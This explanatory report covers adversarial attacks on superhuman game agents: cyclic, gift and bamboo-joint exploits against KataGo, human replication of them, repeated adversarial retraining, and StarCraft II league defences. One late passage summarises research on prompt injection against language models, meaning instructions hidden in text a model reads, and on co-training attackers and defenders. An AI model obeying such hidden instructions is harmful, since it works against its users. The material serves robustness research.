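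"There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs" describes how to carry out the attack. The player makes a small group in the program's territory with barely enough room to live and lets the program surround it. The player then loosely surrounds the program's stones and starts filling the liberties of those stones, even if the race looks lost. This still takes skill. According to the post, Pelrine is at about the sixth amateur dan, roughly comparable to an international master in chess.

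Pelrine's success is also the best evidence that the attacker had found a general weakness, because he could build a ring in many different positions. An attacker with access to KataGo's network could in principle win by memorising a few sequences that happen to confuse it, but those would probably be useless to a human playing someone else's bot.

### A beginner, the attacker and KataGo

One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat both attackers. The team then put the cyclic attacker on KGS for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. KataGo would beat such beginners almost every time. So the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats beginners, and beginners can beat the attacker.

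No rating system that gives each player a single number can describe this. In the Elo system, a player whose rating is d points higher wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win rate of 97.3% corresponds to a lead of about 620 Elo points. KataGo with 4,096 visits has an estimated rating above 4,500, so these games would put the attacker above 5,100, far ahead of any human, yet its games on KGS put it at beginner level. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats a beginner, and the beginner beats the attacker. If their ratings are A, K and B respectively, then A − K, K − B and B − A must all be positive, which is impossible because the three differences always add up to zero.

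The attacker's rating therefore depends mostly on whom it plays. KataGo's rating has a similar but less obvious problem. It correctly predicts results against people who play normally, but not against a beginner-level opponent that builds rings.

The attacker played slightly below its ability in the KGS games because it was still predicting its opponents' moves with KataGo's network. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped much, since its attacks didn't work well even against some versions of KataGo. As training went on, the attacker got worse at beating one very early version. Pelrine suspects that this version made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and that some of them happened to save it, even though it was no better at detecting the traps than other versions.

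This cycle also counts against the hypothesis by Czarnecki and colleagues that cycles become rare near the top level of play. KataGo seems to be close to that level in ordinary games, though its losses show that it doesn't play perfectly. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher whom Lantz interviewed in *go lives*, thinks that a perfect player who didn't know KataGo's weaknesses would gain at most about 14 points on it in a game. Opponents who do know them have won by over 100 points.

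### Are these programs superhuman?

The LessWrong post argues that Go programs probably aren't superhuman, because strong amateurs can reliably beat the best of them. One commenter objected that the humans were only carrying out a strategy that a computer had found using a lot of computation. The author replied that chess players also prepare with computers and still get credit for their wins, since they have to understand an idea well enough to apply it in new positions. This reply seems right, though incomplete. Pelrine had no help during the games, and most players couldn't have done what he did.

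Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, a news story from July 2024, quotes Adam Gleave, head of FAR AI, as saying his team now calls these Go programs "typically superhuman". Wu calls them "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

A match in July 2026 supports the first half of Wu's description. Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with two extra stones at the start, worth about 18 points. He lost the first game and won the others by 4.5 and 11.5 points. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. Morse says Shin did not use the cyclic attack, and that it would no longer have worked in its known form because KataGo had since trained on such positions. Shin needed a head start to win normal games, whereas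 Pelrine, an amateur, had beaten an earlier KataGo after giving it nine stones.

People disagree about the word "superhuman" partly because they use it for different purposes. Average performance matters most to someone who wants a practice partner or an analysis of their games, while worst-case performance matters most to someone relying on the program against an opponent who will look for its weaknesses. Straka and colleagues call their Generals.io agent superhuman based on its ladder results. KataGo would easily have met the same standard before anyone had found the cyclic attack.

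### Attacks on agents in other games

Gleave and colleagues introduced this kind of attack in 2020, using simulated robots that compete with each other. As in Go, the attacker could affect the victim only by acting in the shared environment. But the victims were below human level, and an attacker could often win by slightly changing how they moved. The Go attacks showed that much stronger agents, which choose among distinct moves and search ahead, can also fail badly.

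Recent work has extended the approach to games in which the players cooperate. In these games, an ordinary attacker can easily make the victim score nothing by not doing its share of the work. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a method that prevents this sabotage, so the attacker has to find real weaknesses. In one game, an agent that scored 240 with a copy of itself scored 4.6 with the attacker. The agent had trained with itself, and the two players had always moved around each other clockwise, so it had learned to expect that.

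Other attacks search for difficult situations or change the game itself. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, which searches for varied situations in which an agent fails. It is faster than the Go method because it doesn't have to train an attacker. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studies an adversary that removes some of the victim's possible moves in small poker games and a few other games. In the largest poker game, choosing which moves to remove gave the adversary 4.8 times the advantage of removing them at random. This shows how much an agent depends on certain moves, but a normal opponent couldn't remove them. The cyclic attack is more worrying because it uses only legal moves.

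Most of these newer victims are small or specialised agents. Go is still the best-documented case of an attacker beating an agent that is stronger than any human in normal play.

### What Go adds to the evidence from StarCraft II

AlphaStar's poor scouting may explain some of its losses, but in Go the whole board is visible to both players. KataGo's input included every stone of the wall around its ring, and it still rated the ring as safe. Hidden information therefore can't be the general reason such agents lose to unfamiliar strategies, though it may well have made AlphaStar's problems worse. Both agents probably had too little practice in the positions where they failed, although the evidence for this is much better for KataGo.

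The Go results also rule out two explanations that are hard to exclude for AlphaStar. The cyclic attacker is clearly worse at Go than KataGo, so it can't have won by being the better player. A lack of search doesn't explain the losses either. AlphaStar chooses its actions without searching ahead, but KataGo usually lost even when it searched through millions of positions per move.

AlphaStar's opponents found its weaknesses within 90 games, mostly with rushes and raids that players already used against each other. Many enthusiasts and professionals had practised with KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited the ring weakness. To do so, a player would have had to give up most of the board to build a trap that any competent human would escape. People have no reason to try that in normal play, but an attacker that starts from random moves hasn't learned to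 avoid it.

Human games are therefore good at revealing weaknesses that can be exploited by playing much as people already do, but they can miss others for years. AlphaStar may also have weaknesses that human games would miss, since the exploiters in its league all started from imitation of human play.

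## Attempts to remove the weaknesses

David Wu began training KataGo against the cyclic attack in December 2022, and researchers have since tried other remedies in both Go and StarCraft II. Most of these remedies stop the attacks they were meant to stop. But in the published tests, every repaired Go program lost to at least one attacker later trained against it. Nobody has run this test on a StarCraft II agent, though one agent played professionals who were looking for its weaknesses.

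### Training KataGo on ring positions

At first, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions that already contained a ring. The results of these games taught the network which rings were in danger. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found more such positions online.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence with the attack method of Wang and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the new study. The original attacker no longer won any games against the defended program. After more training, an attacker won 92% of games with a slight variation of the old strategy, using 8% as much computing as the defence. These figures come from a summary that doesn't state how many visits KataGo used, and the detailed results depend heavily on that number.

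| KataGo network | Attacker | KataGo's visits | Attacker's wins | Attacker's computing, as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
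| May 2024 | Retrained cyclic, larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Retrained cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The shares include the compute used to train any earlier attacker from which the new one started. (The original attacker's share is lower than the 14% given by Wang and colleagues because Tseng and colleagues give a higher figure for KataGo's training compute.) Training a new attacker from an existing one takes much less additional compute. The attacker with the larger ring took 293 V100 days beyond its predecessor's training, or 0.7% of what KataGo had used by then.

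In February 2024, Wu added positions from the two attacks on the December network to KataGo's training. By May, the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker lost all 200 of its games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained the attacker with the larger, oblong ring, which again won most of its games.

The undefended KataGo had hardly ever trained on rings whose safety was in doubt. That can't fully explain why the later networks lost, because they had trained on such positions for a year or more. They learned to handle the rings in their training but still lost to some new variants.

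The defence did make attacks harder. Against the undefended network, the original attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo used ten million visits. None of the retrained attackers won as often against the defended networks, even when KataGo used only 65,536 visits. The attacker that beat the December network also built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the defence had left it fewer ways to win.

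### The gift attack

To find a different kind of weakness, the team started another attacker from an early copy of the original, saved before it had learned to build rings. This attacker leads KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but doing so would repeat an earlier whole-board position, which the rules forbid. As a result, a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead survives, which is disastrous for KataGo.

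KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids, so missing information doesn't explain the mistake. According to Tseng and colleagues, the gift wouldn't have helped KataGo even without the rule. The attack also shows that fixing KataGo's weakness against rings would not make it safe.

But the gift attack is easier to stop than the cyclic one. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, well above the 64 visits at which that network becomes superhuman, but its win rate dropped sharply beyond about 1,000 visits. Pelrine could copy the attack when KataGo used a single visit but failed at 256 and 512. The team did not retrain the gift attacker against the May 2024 network, so nobody knows whether a variant would still work.

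### Nine rounds of attack and defence

A few tenths of a percent of games may be too little practice, so Tseng and colleagues gave the undefended network from 2022 far more. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until it stopped improving against that attacker. The attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. The team finished the ninth version of KataGo in January 2024.

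With 256 visits, KataGo soon learned to win over 95% of games against each new attacker, and it could still beat earlier ones. The final version was about 107 Elo points weaker than the original in normal play at 4,096 visits, but still clearly superhuman.

The attacker that then trained against this final version won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Over all the rounds, its training used 26% as much compute as KataGo's. Because that attacker had trained against every version of KataGo, the team also trained new attackers against only the final version. One of them won 81% of games at 512 visits after training with less than 5% as much compute as KataGo.

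The new attack also involves a ring of KataGo's stones, but this one is held together by "bamboo joints", pairs of stones with a gap between them. These joints are normally safe, because if the opponent plays in the gap, the player can still connect at the point next to it. When the attacker threatens to split a joint, KataGo connects it, which fills one of the ring's last liberties. The attacker then captures the whole ring.

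Too little practice can't be the only problem, because KataGo played nearly a fifth of its games against an opponent that built rings and still lost to a different ring. Tseng and colleagues report that even an amateur can defend against all these cyclic attacks practically every time. The usual defense is to capture the attacker's stones inside the ring before the ring itself is in danger. Changing the shape of the inner stones was enough to beat KataGo, but it makes no real difference to a human who knows this defense.

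### A different kind of network

Wu had suspected that the weakness came from the way KataGo's convolutional network passes information between neighbouring points. To test whether convolutional networks are the cause, Tseng and colleagues used self-play to train a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, a type of network that lets distant parts of the board exchange information directly. They estimate that the program is superhuman at 65,536 visits. A version at about the level of a top human won two of three games against professionals.

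The transformer had the same weakness. The original attacker, without further training, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, and a retrained attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat it, in the easiest of his attacks on the defended programs.

The team also built a position on an 11×11 board in which Black was winning. With 512 visits, the transformer put White's chance of winning at 80%. When the team swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate dropped to 2%, which was about right.

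The weakness therefore doesn't require a convolutional network, although Wu's explanation could still be correct for KataGo. A much deeper transformer might do better. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only against itself may never have to correct a mistake that both sides make. Their experiment doesn't test this directly, because both kinds of network learned by self-play. But it suggests that more self-play won't solve the problem, because the transformer became vulnerable early in training and grew more vulnerable as it got stronger.

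Retraining the attacker to target the transformer took 409 V100 days, about 73% of the 563 used to train the transformer itself. The attack is therefore better evidence about the cause of the weakness than about how little compute an attacker needs.

### How far more search helps

More search by the defending program nearly always reduced the attackers' win rates, but by very different amounts. The win rate of the new attacker that uses bamboo joints fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096. Over the same range, the win rate of another new attacker, which passes for its first few moves, fell from 91% to 5%. The attacker from the nine rounds still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, although it had never trained against more than 512 visits.

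Pelrine's attempts to copy the attacks suggest why deeper search works better against the gift attack than against the cyclic attack. In the gift attack, the damage always comes a few moves after the mistake, so KataGo avoids it by searching a little further. A cyclic attack has no fixed length, so the attacker can counter deeper search by setting a trap that takes more moves.

More search also makes a program stronger against ordinary opponents, so Tseng and colleagues measured how much extra search KataGo needs to beat a copy of itself. They found that it needs more than that to beat the strongest attackers. Extra search is a useful defence if the program has time for it, but a poor substitute for judging the position correctly.

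A feature added to KataGo in October 2025 makes its searches more useful to people who study games with it. If a user plays through a variation until the search finds a move it had missed, and then goes back to an earlier position, KataGo can use that discovery when it searches the earlier position again. The feature is off by default, and it helps only after a user has played through the right variation.

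### TStarBot-X and more varied exploiters

In StarCraft II, developers have mostly tried to improve the league itself. In *TStarBot-X* (2020), Han, Xiong and colleagues at Tencent began by rebuilding AlphaStar's league with much less computing power. Their agent processed training data at about a thirtieth of AlphaStar's speed and played only Zerg against Zerg. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on an early attack with either Zerglings or Roaches, and the whole league used few kinds of units.

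AlphaStar's exploiters all started from the same model, trained to imitate human play in general. Han and colleagues instead divided the human games by strategy or by the units used, and trained a separate model on each group. Some exploiters started from these specialists, so they didn't have to discover an unusual strategy by chance. Others started from earlier exploiters that seemed worth developing, and were trained either to be as strong as possible or to balance strength with variety.

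The team also wrote some basic facts about the game into the training as rules, such as that Hydralisks are good against Mutalisks and require certain buildings. This way, the main agent wouldn't have to work them out from millions of games. In the last 15 of the 57 days, the team added a penalty that kept each agent close to its recent version, which made learning faster.

The finished agent beat two Master players 11–0 and 13–0, and two Grandmasters 7–0 and 4–1. These are excellent results, but the Grandmasters played few games, and the agent did not have to use a camera as AlphaStar Final did. The human games also can't be used to tell which changes helped, because the finished agent had all of them. The new league produced a much wider range of units and strategies than the rebuilt AlphaStar league, which is more relevant to the problem of unfamiliar strategies than the wins against humans.

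### ROA-Star's exploiters and scouting

Huang, Wu and colleagues, another Tencent team, found that the exploiters in their copy of AlphaStar's league gradually stopped finding weaknesses as the main agent improved. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023), they gave most exploiters a particular strategy to pursue. Their agent, ROA-Star, plays only Protoss against Protoss on one map.

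The team chose 193 strategies from about 121,000 human games. About 30% of exploiters start as copies of the main agent and receive a strategy that it already often wins with, so they can spend all their training on carrying it out better. Half of the exploiters start from a model trained to imitate human play and receive a strategy that the main agent can't carry out properly. The remaining 20% choose their strategies freely, as in AlphaStar.

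For the unpractised strategies, the team had to change the rewards. Under AlphaStar's rewards, an exploiter could get some reward for making the common units in a build order while leaving out the one the strategy depended on. ROA-Star rewards each correct item only up to the first mistake, and training pushes the agent towards the item it should have made. In six such strategies of 16 to 20 items, exploiters with the old rewards never made the last item correctly. Exploiters with the new rewards did so 50% to 80% of the time when every earlier item was correct.

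Huang and colleagues also tried to correct AlphaStar's poor scouting. They trained a separate network on human games to predict what the fog was hiding, including how many units the opponent had and whether it had placed buildings outside its base. All agents received a summary from this network. They also earned a reward when its predictions improved. The error of the predictions at time t is

H(t) = −Σ_i y_i log P_i

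where y_i is 1 for each true answer and 0 for the others, and P_i is the probability that the network gave to that answer. The reward is

r = max(H(t) − H(t_min), 0)

where t_min is the moment in the next 30 seconds when the error is lowest. Suppose the only question is whether the opponent has a hidden building, and it does. If a scout raises the predicted probability from 10% to 90%, the error falls from 2.30 to 0.11 and the agent earns about 2.2.

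Scouting doesn't help an agent win until it knows how to respond to what it sees. The scouting reward keeps the agent scouting while it learns to respond. In test games, agents with the prediction network and the scouting reward found new enemy buildings much sooner. They also won more often against opponents with fixed strategies.

| Opponent's strategy | Win rate without prediction and scouting reward | Win rate with both |
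|---|---|---|
| Void Rays (flying warships) | 54% | 60% |
| Dark Templars from a hidden building | 50% | 56% |
| Stalkers that can jump short distances | 22% | 52% |
| Disruptors (slow units with powerful explosive shots) | 48% | 58% |

The improvement against Stalkers is large, and the other improvements are modest. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the prediction network from that of the reward.

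For a wider test, the team trained ROA-Star and its copy of AlphaStar for ten days each with the same computing power, then played each main agent against every agent from both leagues. The copy's lowest win rate was 1% and ROA-Star's was 44%, while their averages were 70% and 84%. ROA-Star had an advantage in this test because it had trained against many of the specialists and the copy hadn't. The copy also had far less computing power than DeepMind's original. Most importantly, nobody trained a new attacker against the finished ROA-Star, and the defended Go programs lost to attackers trained in that way.

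### Professionals looking for weaknesses in ROA-Star

After 50 days of training, ROA-Star played 20 games against each of three professionals, who ranked 19th, 25th and 39th among Protoss players. Each played ten games in one session and ten a week later, and could watch replays during the breaks. Huang and colleagues encouraged them to try different ways of finding the agent's weaknesses. Two chose to be paid mainly for winning. These conditions resemble the Stratego match with Pim Niemeijer much more than AlphaStar's anonymous ladder games.

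| Opponent | Protoss ranking | ROA-Star's wins | ROA-Star's losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| herO | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Jieshi | 19 | 10 | 10 |
| Cyan | 25 | 12 | 8 |
| MacSed | 39 | 10 | 10 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the three players found no strategy that could beat the agent consistently. This is reasonable, and no one has shown as much for AlphaStar. But they also report that ROA-Star led all three players early on and that its win rate fell as they learned more about it. Since two of the series ended 10–10, the players in those series must have won more than half of the games after the agent took its lead. The overall score therefore probably overstates how well the agent would do against someone who already knew it.

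These results don't support the paper's claim that ROA-Star is superhuman. ROA-Star won 53% of the 60 games against the three professionals, and its 3–2 score against herO comes from two short matches, one won and one lost. It could also reach nearly 800 actions per minute in bursts, so some of its wins may be due more to speed than to strategy.

In the team's video, ROA-Star scouts and stops a professional's cannon rush. This is encouraging because AlphaStar often lost to cannon rushes, but a single selected game can't show how ROA-Star handles the many ways of placing the pylons.

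### Why defences don't cover the next attack

An agent trained against an attacker only has to learn enough to beat that attacker. KataGo could do this by recognising certain rings, without learning a general rule for all of them. A ring can be large or small, lie almost anywhere on the board and contain inner stones of many shapes. Just five sizes, five places and four inner shapes would give a hundred combinations.

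Finding the attacks also takes a lot of compute. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 V100 GPU days, while training KataGo's defences took only 282. That is an average of 568 days per attack, so a hundred attacks would take about 57,000 days, more than KataGo's entire training up to May 2024. Developers wouldn't need a separate attack for every combination, because each defence presumably covers some similar rings, but nobody knows how many attacks would be enough.

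Attacks sometimes worked better against other programs than defences worked against other attacks. The final attacker from the nine rounds won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 KataGo, although it had never trained against that version, which had learned its defence differently.

ROA-Star's league has a similar limit. Its 193 strategies describe which units and buildings a player makes, so they cover many human build orders but not every way of using those units and buildings. They also include only strategies that humans in the dataset had played.

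### Reasons to expect better defences

All nine rounds of defensive training took only about 1% of the compute KataGo had already used, which is encouraging. If researchers could find varied attacks without much compute, they could train against far more of them. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program.

KataGo has overcome at least one other weakness in this way. Early versions misplayed the Flying Dagger, a difficult opening sequence, until Wu added positions from it to the training. The transformer program had trained without those positions, and it lost a game to the professional Ryan Li after misplaying the same opening. However, the Flying Dagger always begins from a known corner position, so it is probably easier to cover in training than rings are.

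Attackers need to be varied as well as numerous. *GPT-Red* (July 2026) reports on this problem in language models, where an attacker uses prompt injection, hiding instructions in text that the model reads. Training attackers and defenders together made the defenders better at resisting attacks they had not trained against. The attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks, but training them against several defenders at once made their attacks more varied. This supports the idea behind ROA-Star's exploiters, though resisting held-out attacks better doesn't show that a defender would survive a new attacker trained against it.

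Tseng and colleagues also suggest two defenses that they did not test. One is to train Go programs in populations, as AlphaStar's league did. The other is to let a program keep learning while someone attacks it. All their attackers trained against programs that had stopped learning, and a program that adapted to the attack would be a harder target.

### Defended agents in 2026

The May 2024 network was the last of its size that Tseng and colleagues attacked. KataGo began releasing larger, stronger networks on 2 May 2024, and nobody seems to have published a test of an attacker trained against them. Nate Morse's remark that the known cyclic attack no longer works is plausible, but the defended networks of 2023 and 2024 also resisted the known attacks and then lost to retrained ones. Current networks may well be vulnerable to retrained attacks too, although there is no direct evidence either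 way.

Shin Jinseo's match in July 2026 doesn't settle this, because he was not trying to exploit a blind spot. In the second game he chose the Flying Dagger, which KataGo now handles well. According to 羊城晚报, he wanted to fill as much of the board as possible early, so that KataGo would have less room to overcome his two-stone head start.

ROA-Star's 60 games from 2023 still seem to be the most thorough published test of a StarCraft II agent against people trying to exploit it. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) devotes most of its discussion of competitive StarCraft II to AlphaStar's league. Newer agents built on language models have mostly played the game's built-in opponents, which don't search for an agent's weaknesses.
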